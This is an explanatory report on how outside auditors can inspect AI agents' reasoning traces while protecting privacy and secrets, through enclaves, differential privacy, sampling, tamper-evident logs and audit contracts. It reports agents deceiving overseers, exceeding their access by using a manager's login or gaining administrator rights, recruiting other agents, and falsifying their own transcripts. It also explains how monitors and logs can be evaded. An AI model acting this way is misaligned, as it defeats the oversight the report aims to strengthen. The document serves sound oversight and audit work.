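The first test with real secrets on both sides came in the summer of 2026. Google provided Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model. AVERI, the non-profit auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, brought test prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that runs AI benchmarks. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second evaluation with its own prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026),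 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced the results of the collaboration on August 27, and the method works like this:

1. The model's owner gathers its model and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers its prompts and evaluation code.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Each party checks the signed statement of what software is running.
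4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions to test against.
5. Each uploads its secrets and code in encrypted form, hiding parts of the code if necessary.
6. Each reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the evaluation and sends the result to whoever the parties agreed should receive it.

The enclave ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor that encrypts memory and a single NVIDIA H100 GPU. Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses, then gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a safety score, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) points out, so the public learned that the method can work but not how safe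 Gemini is.

Trask and colleagues put the extra computing overhead at less than 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 article by NVIDIA about its own chip, not from the pilot. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, which fits the timings from 2024.

They also admit some gaps. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some proprietary code that nobody outside Google could inspect or check against the agreed list. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders couldn't reproduce its builds because each one includes private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation.

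AVERI's assurance that Google didn't see the prompts therefore depends partly on Google. The arrangement is still clearly better than sending prompts through an API, where an engineer could copy them into a training set by mistake. It gives weaker protection against deliberate cheating by a company than against such mistakes.

### A proposal for stored traces

All three pilots protected test prompts, model weights or both, and none analysed traces that a developer already held. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI took the model's full responses out of the enclave, which was harmless because they were responses to AVERI's own prompts. If the enclave held customer traces, taking out the full text would show the auditor the data the enclave was meant to hide.

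The following adaptation is a proposal. The developer loads traces, the auditor loads a classifier, and only counts come out.

1. The two sides agree on what may leave the enclave. This might be the number of runs that show each of 12 behaviours, with no other text.
2. The developer provides invented transcripts in the same format as the real ones, and the auditor uses them to build and test its classifier.
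3. Both sides check the enclave's attestation. They then review and approve the code that reads the traces, runs the classifier and releases the counts.
4. The developer loads the traces and the auditor loads the classifier's instructions, each encrypted for that enclave.
5. The enclave runs the classifier and sends the counts to both sides at the same moment, so that the developer can't suppress a bad result.
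6. The enclave deletes the traces and shuts down.

The auditor might learn, without seeing any customer's order, that 14 of 200 runs by the shop's refund agent used a manager's login, and that in 9 of those the model wrote that the manager wouldn't notice. The developer would still need a legal basis for using customers' data this way, but could more easily show that it had kept the use to a minimum.

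In some ways this would be easier than testing Gemini. The developer supplies only data, so it has no model code to hide. The classifier can be an open-weight model small enough for one GPU, whereas testing the largest commercial models would need many enclaves working together.

According to MINT Research, Apollo Research has suggested a simpler version for traces from training, in which the evaluator would send grading instructions and the developer would run them on its own machines. This could start immediately, but the developer would see the instructions and the evaluator would have to trust the developer's scores.

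### How the counts could leak or mislead

Even a sentence or two about each case can leak a secret. A model asked to explain how an agent got the manager's login may well include the password, and the code that releases the result can't reliably recognise a secret in free text. Auditors will still be tempted to ask for summaries, because they are more informative than a number, and Brundage and colleagues suggest AI-written summaries as a way to share material that is too sensitive to hand over directly.

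Even counts can leak sensitive information. If the auditor asks how many runs mention both Maria Okafor and diabetes, an answer of 1 reveals something about her health. A dishonest auditor could also write a classifier whose counts encode text from the transcripts. With 1,300 transcripts, each count can take 1,301 values, so 12 counts could encode about 15 characters, enough for most passwords. The developer can limit the number of questions and withhold very small counts. If the developer also wants to check that the questions are appropriate but the auditor wants to keep them secret, a third person whom both sides trust could read them.

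A harder problem is that a classifier finds only what someone has designed it to find. On their first visit, the reviewers of the Hugging Face attack could not have used an enclave to count the messages PHASEONE had sent, because they didn't yet know PHASEONE was an agent. According to MINT Research, OpenAI similarly improved its search for misbehaviour in old training traces by using what its investigation had already found. An auditor who has never read any traces from an incident would have to guess what to count.

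The auditor also can't check the classifier's mistakes. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 runs contain a serious deception. The classifier finds 9 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the honest runs, or about 100, so the total count is about 109. Even if the auditor knows the error rates, it can't tell how many flags are false alarms, because chance alone could easily make that number 85 or 115. The count is therefore compatible with 10 deceptions, 20 or none.

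If the auditor could read the 109 flagged runs, it would soon find the 9 real ones, and the enclave would still keep the other 9,891 private. This may be the enclave's most practical use. The auditor could read the flagged runs on the developer's premises, along with a few unflagged ones to look for misses. UK AISI built its transcript tool, Transect, partly so that evaluators can check their interpretation against the transcript. They can't do that in an audit that releases only counts.

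Attestation proves which software ran but not that the traces are genuine. If the developer has deleted or edited the worst runs, the enclave will accurately count the falsified data. A developer can make this harder by committing to its log before it knows what the auditor will ask. Beers and Toner expect future versions of OpenMined's software to help stop companies from deleting records or swapping models. Until something like that works, the auditor should describe the result as a count of the traces the developer supplied.

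### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have broken enclaves many times. Some have inferred secrets from side effects, such as how long an operation takes. Others have disturbed the chip until it made an error they could exploit, or made the processor treat two memory addresses as one. Manufacturers release fixes for many of these flaws, and the signed attestation statement includes version numbers, so the auditor can refuse to use an outdated machine.

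Attacks by someone who can open the server are harder to fix. In October 2025, academic researchers published one called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to intercept data moving between the processor and the memory. They extracted keys used to sign attestations, which an attacker could use to make an ordinary computer pass for an enclave. Intel and AMD say their enclaves aren't designed to withstand this kind of physical attack.

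It therefore matters who hosts the machine. If the developer does, a successful attack can't expose the traces to anyone new, since the developer already has them. But the developer could read the auditor's secret instructions or forge the counts. A neutral cloud company has less reason to forge anything, but a breach there would expose the traces to an outsider. For customer data, having the developer host the machine seems better unless the auditor has reason to suspect fraud.

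Schnabl and colleagues point out that the parties can repeat an audit on enclaves from different manufacturers. Someone would then have to break all of them to forge the result. But the secrets would be on every machine, so breaking one would be enough to steal them.

Large companies already accept the remaining risk for their customers' data. Google Cloud says its enclaves with Intel processors and NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs support Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. But Apple isn't trying to catch Google cheating, whereas an auditor has to consider that the company it audits might cheat.

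### Overviews of many conversations

Anthropic's Clio, described in December 2024, is another way to look for patterns that nobody anticipated. A model summarises each conversation under instructions to leave out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups that are too small, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Anthropic's staff can then see what people use Claude for, and how often, without reading the conversations.

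Anthropic tried Clio on a million conversations and reported that the tool found harmful requests its safety classifiers had missed, for example when Claude was translating. An auditor checking a monitor would be looking for such gaps, and could use Clio's overview to decide what to count in an enclave.

Clio is less suitable for finding rare failures. A single agent that tried to escape its controls would probably fall into a group too small to keep, or go unnoticed in a large group about fixing software. The model writing the summaries may also accept an agent's excuse, as METR's analysing agents did. The privacy protection depends on models following instructions, which they don't always do. Someone who planted enough similar conversations might also get a small group above the minimum size.

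Later systems add a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. One of them, Urania, which Google researchers published in 2025, produces overviews much like Clio's. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025), sysdesign-wiki's summary of a Google Research post, reports that Google has also combined the guarantee with an enclave. Inside the enclave, a small open model analyses data from the Recorder app on Pixel phones, and the only output is a chart of totals with random noise added. Google publishes the code in a tamper-evident log so outsiders can check the process. This is close to the proposal for stored traces, except that Google chose the questions itself.

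### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. It adds a small random amount to the true answer so that the published result would be almost as likely without that person's data.

In the formal definition, D and D′ are two sets of records that differ only in one person's data, and M is the method that produces the published result. M is differentially private if, for every possible result x,

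Pr[M(D) = x] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) = x]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0, the probability of any result would be the same with or without the person, so the result would reveal nothing about anyone and be useless. At ε = 1, the value Google used for Recorder, one of these two probabilities can be at most about 2.7 times the other.

Suppose 14 of the shop's refund runs used a manager's login, and one of them was Maria Okafor's. Without her, the true count would be 13. Assume for now that each customer appears in only one run. A standard way to get ε = 1 is to add a random whole number to the count. The most likely number is 0, and numbers further from 0 are less likely. The table shows how likely each published count would be.

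| Published count | With Maria's run (true count 14) | Without it (true count 13) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.3% | 17.0% |
| 13 | 17.0% | 46.2% |
| 14 | 46.2% | 17.0% |
| 15 | 17.0% | 6.3% |
| 16 | 6.3% | 2.3% |

In every row, the larger figure is about 2.7 times the smaller. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that Maria's run was among those counted would raise that estimate to at most 73% after seeing the result. The auditor still gets a useful answer, because the published count is within 2 of the true count about 93% of the time.

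The protection weakens with every question. Ten counts about the same people, each with ε = 1, can add up to ε = 10, which allows one probability to be about 22,000 times the other. The two sides therefore have to set a total ε for the whole audit and divide it among the questions.

The noise must also grow with the number of runs one person can appear in. If a regular customer could be in 20 runs, the noise must be about 20 times as large, which would obscure a count of 14 but hardly affect a count of 14,000. Differential privacy is therefore best for common behaviours in large collections.

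Differential privacy is a poor choice when the auditor needs to know whether something ever happened. If no agent tried to disable its monitor, the noise in this example would still produce a count of 1 about 17% of the time. For such claims the auditor needs the exact number, so the developer should use traces without customer data or let someone read the few flagged cases. Differential privacy also does not protect trade secrets, because a training method that affects thousands of runs will be visible in the totals even if the noise hides each customer.

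### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer could run an agreed classifier on its traces and publish how many it flagged, with a proof that the result came from running that classifier on a set of traces with a particular fingerprint. Anyone could check the proof without having to trust a chip manufacturer.

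The main obstacle is speed. Schnabl and colleagues say that verifying an AI model's work this way is orders of magnitude slower than using their enclave. In 2024, a system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes on a GPU to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed a text of about 2,000 tokens correctly. At that rate, proving the classification of one transcript of five million tokens would take about 25 days. Newer systems may be considerably faster, but auditing 1,300 such transcripts would require an enormous speedup.

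The developer would also see what the auditor was looking for, because whoever produces the proof normally needs both the traces and the classifier. Bucknall and colleagues found that the zero-knowledge audits proposed by 2025 all assumed this. The proof would apply only to the traces the developer chose to use, which might not be genuine.

Proving simple claims is more realistic because the proof doesn't have to cover an AI model. A developer that says its monitor scanned every conversation in September could prove that each entry in its list of conversations has a matching entry in its list of scans, without revealing either list.

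## Drawing a sample and checking that it is complete

Software that counts cases finds only what someone designed it to find, so most audits still need people to read some traces. Reading a sample instead of the whole log reduces the privacy, trade-secret and security risks. Suppose the shop's agent has handled a million refunds and an auditor reads 3,000 of the runs. The auditor sees far fewer customers' orders, and a thief who breaks into the auditor's systems gets much less reasoning text to train a model on. The developer's specialists also have fewer hazardous passages to review, so they can check each one properly. Sampling gives less protection to secrets like those in the Kestrel trace, because a single passage can reveal them.

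In return, the auditor gives up certainty. A clean sample can show that a behaviour is rare, but not that it never happens.

### How many traces to read

Suppose the auditor reads n runs picked at random and finds none in which the agent used a manager's login. Let p be the true share of runs in which it did. The chance that one random run is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. The auditor looks for the value of p at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

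(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an auditor finds no cases of a problem in a random sample of n traces, they can say with 95% confidence that the problem's rate is below 3/n, because a higher rate would produce such a sample less than one time in 20. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the auditor finds one case, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

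The sample size an audit needs hardly depends on the size of the log. A sample of 3,000 runs with no problems rules out a problem rate above 1 in 1,000, whether the log has a million runs or a billion. An audit therefore needs far fewer records than the 20 million conversations in the New York Times case.

The table applies the rule to blocks of reasoning, each of which is the stretch between two actions. It uses the rate of private items that Panfilov and colleagues found in public agent sessions, about 0.3% of blocks. It assumes that a block is 1,000 tokens long and takes about three minutes to read.

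| Rate to rule out | Blocks to read | Blocks with private items | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 | 15 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 | 150 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 98 | 1,500 hours |

For one person, 150 hours is about four working weeks and 1,500 hours is about nine months.

The exposure figures are probably too low for a real audit, because commercial services handle more sensitive data than people choose to publish. For example, almost all of the shop's refund runs would involve a customer.

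The figures also depend on whether the auditor samples blocks or whole runs. A claim about runs needs a sample of runs, because an auditor would learn little about the other runs from 3,000 blocks drawn from the same few. The public sessions averaged 47 blocks each, and 4.9% of the sessions had a private item somewhere in the reasoning. At that rate, about 147 of 3,000 whole sessions would have private items in the reasoning, as would about 1,470 of 30,000. Tool results could add to these counts.

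Whole transcripts can also be too long for people to read. At five million tokens each, as in the Hugging Face case, 3,000 transcripts would take one person about 750,000 hours. An AI model then has to do most of the reading, and the cases it misses weaken the result. If the model detects only half of the cases, finding none in 3,000 transcripts rules out a rate above 2 in 1,000, and the auditor needs 6,000 transcripts to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000. The auditor can estimate how many cases the model misses by planting invented ones in the sample.

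### Random, flagged and stratified samples

A purely random sample wastes much of the auditor's time on uneventful runs, so developers may suggest that the auditor read the runs their monitor flagged. Suppose 1,000 of the million refund runs involve a serious deception. The monitor flags 10,000 runs, including 600 of the deceptive ones, and misses the other 400.

The auditor could instead draw a stratified sample, dividing the log into groups and sampling each separately. The agent opened a file of passwords in 20,000 of the unflagged runs, and those runs include 300 of the missed deceptions. The auditor reads 500 flagged runs, 1,500 unflagged password runs and 1,000 other unflagged runs. The table shows what each design would find on average.

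| 3,000 runs drawn | Deceptions found | Of those, missed by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 1 |
| From flagged runs only | 180 | 0 |
| Stratified | 53 | 23 |

Reading the flagged sample is the best way to learn what the agent's deceptions look like and whether the developer followed up on its alarms. But even if the auditor read all 10,000 flagged runs, they would not see any deceptions that were never flagged.

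Testing the monitor requires many unflagged runs. If the auditor drew all 3,000 runs at random from the unflagged ones, there would be about a 30% chance of finding none of the 400 missed deceptions. The auditor could then say only that the monitor had missed fewer than 990. The monitor caught 600, so it might have caught as few as 38% of all deceptions. A developer that presented this clean sample as proof of a good monitor would be badly overstating the evidence.

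The stratified sample did well because the auditor guessed correctly that passwords mattered. If the missed deceptions had been elsewhere, the 1,500 password runs would have contained none of them, so some of the sample should always come from runs that nobody suspects. The auditor also has to weight the results, because each sampled password run stands for about 13 others, while each sampled run from the largest group stands for 970. Without weighting, 53 cases in 3,000 runs would suggest a deception rate of 1.8%, when the true rate is 0.1%.

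### Behaviour that only linked transcripts show

Random sampling works best when each run can be judged by itself, but many runs in the Hugging Face attack couldn't be. Some agents looked for others that had little of their budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. An auditor who read only a recruit's transcript could mistake it for an ordinary failed run.

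A random sample would still have shown signs of coordination, because about 1,200 agents used the main message board. When METR picked 30 of their transcripts at random, nine of the agents had received work that led back to a single coordinator. But if only five agents in a log of 50,000 were plotting together, a random sample of 300 would have about a 3% chance of including even one of them.

Understanding the plot is even harder, because the auditor needs both sides of each exchange. A 10% sample of transcripts will include both the sender's and the reader's transcripts for only about 1% of exchanges between two agents. A 1% sample will include both for only 1 in 10,000 exchanges.

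The auditor should therefore have the right to request the transcript of every agent that a sampled agent exchanged messages with, and the contents of any message board or shared folder they used. This exposes more data, but only where something in the sample justifies it. The extra transcripts are not a random sample, so the auditor should leave them out of any estimated rate.

### Committing to the log before the draw

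All this arithmetic assumes that the auditor is drawing from the whole log. A developer that removed the worst runs beforehand could safely let the auditor pick at random from what was left. A cryptographic commitment makes removal after a certain date detectable, without showing anyone the traces:

1. The developer adds a random string to each trace and calculates a digital fingerprint of the result. The random string stops outsiders from guessing a short trace and testing the guess against its fingerprint.
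2. It joins the fingerprints in pairs, calculates a fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until a single fingerprint covers the whole log. Computer scientists call this structure a Merkle tree.
3. It publishes that fingerprint and the number of traces.
4. Only then does the auditor pick entries at random.
5. For each entry, the developer hands over the trace, its random string and the few other fingerprints needed to recalculate the published one. If anyone has changed the trace, the result won't match.

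For a million traces, the developer has to supply only 20 other fingerprints per entry. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the idea to AI agents, notes that a similar public log already protects the certificates that browsers use to check websites.

Suppose the developer can't produce 1% of the traces it committed to. The chance that 300 random draws include none of them is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of drawing at least one missing trace is about 95%. This is the rule of three again, since 3/300 is 1%.

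The same test is poor at catching a developer that deletes only the ten most damaging runs out of a million, because even 3,000 draws would include one of them only about 3% of the time. Nobody has to read a trace to check its fingerprint, so the auditor's software could check all million on the developer's machines and report any that were missing or changed.

Some traces will be missing for good reasons, for example because a customer used a legal right to have data erased. The developer can delete the text and keep its fingerprint, so the auditor can still verify the rest of the log. *NovaFabric* (2026), a proposal for sealed records of agent runs, addresses the conflict between erasure and unchangeable records by having the system attest to each redaction. The auditor should ask for a list of erased entries with dates and reasons, and look into any sudden increase in erasures before the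 audit.

### A published design and its cost

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes what may be the most detailed published design for such a log. The software records each action an agent takes, along with any human approval and the result. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can remove or reorder entries unnoticed. The software groups entries into batches and posts a fingerprint for each batch on a public blockchain.

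In tests on artificial workloads, the full version detected every attempt to edit, delete or reorder entries, with no false alarms. It added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action, and posting the fingerprints cost $2.30 per 100,000 actions, so expense and overhead are weak excuses for not keeping such a log. The blockchain is optional for an audit. The researchers accept that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when both sides have already agreed on an auditor.

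The design also suits random sampling. The software encrypts each entry with its own key, so an auditor who picks 300 entries can receive 300 keys and open only those entries. This protection works only if the developer hands over just those keys, because a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could open every entry in it.

The design's main drawback for auditors of reasoning is that it deliberately leaves the reasoning out. Bindschaedler and colleagues cite privacy and intellectual property, and add that developers' contracts may forbid logging it. A developer could add its own traces as another encrypted field, and the published fingerprints would reveal nothing about them.

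### What a commitment cannot show

Bindschaedler and colleagues also state that their system doesn't guarantee that the log is complete. It protects the entries that reach the log, but an action that nobody recorded leaves no gap to show that it is missing.

Zhao (2026) gives a short proof of this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. The proof compares two possible versions of September. In one, every refund had proper approval, while in the other, the agent also made an unapproved refund and never logged it. The two logs are identical, so a test that uses only the log must give the same result for both and can't establish that every refund had approval. Signatures and fingerprints don't help, because they also match in both versions. A single genuine log entry showing an unapproved refund would still be enough to disprove the claim.

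Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested the same problem in practice by making an agent program write false records in 28 runs, leaving out something the model had written or adding a sentence it hadn't. The program's own chain of fingerprints still passed verification every time. Without any tampering, SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, left model replies out of its records in 19 of 28 runs, and the records looked complete.

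Careful reading did not reliably detect altered records. When researchers altered one passage in each of 115 records, the AI reader they judged best flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. Another AI reader flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the untouched ones. Human readers, deciding by majority, caught 37% of the altered records.

A second log, kept outside the agent program, worked much better. The researchers compared the two logs, looking for anything that appeared in only one. In one set of runs, they fixed the rules in advance and detected 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms among 84 untouched records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

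The law doesn't specify who should keep the second log. From December 2027, Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, but Zhao points out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. Zhao recommends naming a second party or system to log each important kind of action. For outgoing email, this could be the mail server that every message must pass through. When the developer is under audit, a log kept by another of its teams is only partly independent, so records held by a customer, a cloud company or a payment processor are better evidence.

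### Comparing the log with the bills

Billing records are a promising second source because developers charge for reasoning tokens even when they hide the reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues treated the reported token counts as exact for this reason and used them to check whether a trace they had recovered was about the right length.

An auditor could check a whole log against the bills in the same way. Suppose the bills for September list a million refund runs and the log has 998,000. The auditor would ask about the missing 2,000, some of which may belong to customers whose contracts forbid storage. The auditor would also compare the length of each logged trace with the number of reasoning tokens billed. If the developer billed 1,400 tokens for a run and the trace has 900, someone may have cut part of it. The developer could hide a run completely only by giving up the payment or falsifying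 the bill too.

The auditor can do some of this without seeing the text. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a developer commit to numerical fingerprints of its hidden reasoning tokens, so that an auditor can check a random selection against the bill. A second test checks for padding by measuring how relevant the sampled reasoning is to the answer. In experiments, the method detected up to 94.7% of inflated token counts. It is meant to protect customers from paying for tokens the model never produced, whereas a safety auditor is looking for tokens the model produced that are missing from the log. The commitment could serve both purposes, but nobody seems to have tested it for missing traces.

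Checking traces against bills won't catch a trace that someone has rewritten to the same length, and there are no customer bills for the developer's internal agents and training runs. For those, the auditor could compare the log with records of computing time, preferably from an outside cloud company. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) warns that cryptographic checks give little assurance when one company controls the whole process. It instead uses the question and the answer to estimate how many hidden tokens a model used. An auditor might use such estimates to look for groups of suspiciously short traces, though token use varies too much between subjects and prompts for one short trace to prove anything.

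Customers can provide a more direct check, since some already store encrypted copies of their agents' reasoning. The auditor could ask willing customers for the identifying numbers of 300 runs, chosen without telling the developer, and look them up in the log. If all 300 are there, the rule of three suggests that less than 1% of those customers' runs are missing.

### When the agents falsify the record

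In the Hugging Face case, the agents falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The false entries were already false when they reached the log, so a commitment would have protected them just as it would the true ones.

Falsified transcripts were much easier to sample than to notice. At a rate of 7%, a random draw of 43 transcripts has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. METR's first search for deception, which used an AI model, missed the falsification. The reviewers discovered it in follow-up work on their third visit and then searched for it specifically. That search still missed several cases, including one involving the agent that had started the main message board, so the true share is probably above 7%.

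METR could also compare the transcripts with a second record, the message board. On the final visit, it took 100 random messages and looked for the action that had written each one. It found the exact action for 93 and identified the likely agent for six more, leaving one unexplained. With one failure in 100, the rule gives an upper limit of about 4.7% on the share of unexplained messages. This fits METR's estimate that its transcripts came from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. The transcripts contained only a little over 90% of the activity itself, because some ended early and others lost sections when the agents' working environments reset.

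The board wasn't fully trustworthy either. By July 19, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied it on July 20. METR thinks any tampering is unlikely to have affected the data much, but couldn't rule it out. A developer that wants a dependable second record should write it to a system that its agents can't reach, and publish the fingerprints at least every hour so that an intruder has little time to change anything unnoticed.

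## Agreeing who sees the traces and what may be published

An auditor can draw a sample of traces, compare it with the bills and request more only if the developer has agreed. Few laws give auditors these rights, so most of the rights have to come from a contract. The contract also specifies who may read the traces, what happens to the readers' notes and how much may be made public. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated such contracts with embedded evaluators, auditors who work temporarily inside a developer's offices or systems.

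### The September pledges and the White House accord

According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the heads of several AI companies argued in September that the industry should control the pace of its progress, starting by admitting embedded evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Days after Amodei's statement, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence", but that companies should still be able to protect sensitive information.

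Neither promise is precise, because employees differ widely in what they can access, and a company that removes a secret from a report exercises some editorial control even if it doesn't change the conclusion.

The White House accord of September 29 is vaguer. Six companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The one-page document doesn't specify how the reviews should work. A company could arguably satisfy the accord by having an auditor read its safety policies but none of its traces.

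### What the companies asked for in October

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that it reserved approval for reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

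OpenAI's reply doesn't rule out a good deal of control. Almost everything an auditor learns inside a company is confidential, so a developer that alone decides what counts as confidential can remove the evidence for almost any finding. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies routinely use such clauses with suppliers, but suppliers, unlike auditors, aren't there to tell the public whether the company's claims are true.

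### Anthropic's terms for METR and for Faculty

On October 15, Anthropic announced much more generous terms for METR. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools "on a par" with those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

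Without details of the model's architecture, METR can conclude less from the traces. It can't repeat its judgement from the spring that the best models couldn't reason at length without writing their reasoning down. Anthropic has a good reason for caution, because a rival could copy an architecture. It could instead give METR a signed statement saying only how much reasoning the model can do before it writes anything.

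Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is less advanced. In September, Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator, whose work would include model evaluations and adversarial testing. In October, the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Anthropic said its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

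Anthropic plans three tiers of access for auditors. Auditors in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR, which had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, is in the top tier and also gets employee-like access. The tiers let Anthropic find out whether an auditor can keep information confidential before sharing more.

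The tiers also give a new auditor a reason to please the company. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. Anthropic could reduce this incentive by publishing the criteria for moving up a tier in advance and limiting them to competence and security.

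### OpenAI's agreements of November 16

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. The newsletter thezvi quotes the parties' announcements at length.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to test four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developer, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

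METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. The scope of a second assessment, of the monitoring system, is not yet agreed. Transluce, a non-profit research group, will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit.

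The table gives the terms as the announcements and press accounts describe them. A dash marks a term they leave open.

| Developer and auditor | Access | Duration | Redaction and publication | Are raw traces named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Like an in-house risk assessor's, without customer data, privileged material or architecture | – | No veto; redactions in set categories, which METR may criticise | No |
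| Anthropic and Faculty | Under negotiation in October | – | More limited than METR's | No |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Selected models, training data, flagged behaviour, approved staff | Four months | Two public reports; Apollo may explain the effect of redactions | No, but one claim concerns reasoning |
| OpenAI and METR | Model versions, rollouts and monitoring records from one training run | – | – | Implied by "rollouts" |
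| OpenAI and Transluce | Selected models, alignment tests and results | Six weeks | No public results on internal-only models | No |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Internal models, including during training | – | Some findings public | No |

A rollout is the record of a model's attempt at a task, so it would normally include the reasoning. But a developer could supply rollouts with the reasoning summarised and still claim to have complied with the contract. The contract should therefore say "including the unedited reasoning". METR set a precedent in the Frontier Risk Report by naming raw chains of thought when it described its access.

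### Scope and named people

A developer wants a narrow scope because every extra question takes staff time and exposes more secrets, while an auditor wants to follow the evidence wherever it leads. In the OpenAI agreement, METR sets its own priorities and chooses its own searches within the selected run, which is a sensible but limited compromise. The agreement covers only one run, and OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. If METR finds that the behaviour began in an earlier run, it will have to negotiate again.

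A better clause would state the claims under test, list the sources of traces the auditor may use, and let the auditor request related records when a sampled trace gives a specific reason to. For "employee-like access", the drafters could use the wording of METR's October proposal, quoted by Mother Jones, which asks for access comparable to what "an employee studying similar questions would typically have". This standard is narrower than unrestricted access to the company, and a third party could check whether it was met.

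The developer and the auditor also have to agree in the contract on who may read the traces. The developer wants to know who will read its secrets, and the auditor doesn't want its toughest reviewer excluded. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the research teams, and it can choose which staff they speak to. A fairer clause would let the developer reject a person only within a week and on stated security grounds, and would let the auditor publish the number of rejections.

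Interviews need similar rules. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. She told NPR that employees help outsiders "find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

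Slack messages are a harder case than interviews because they contain staff gossip and other companies' secrets as well as evidence. The auditor could search only the channels of the teams whose work it is assessing.

### Conflicts of interest and work for rivals

Developers worry about conflicts of interest when an auditor has ties to a competitor, but the public should also worry about auditors who hope for a job or contract from the developer.

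The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, has published rules for independent evaluations called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the rules' employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator whose sister works at the company he is assessing and offers him a job there at four times his salary. The rules also require evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor, but do not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them.

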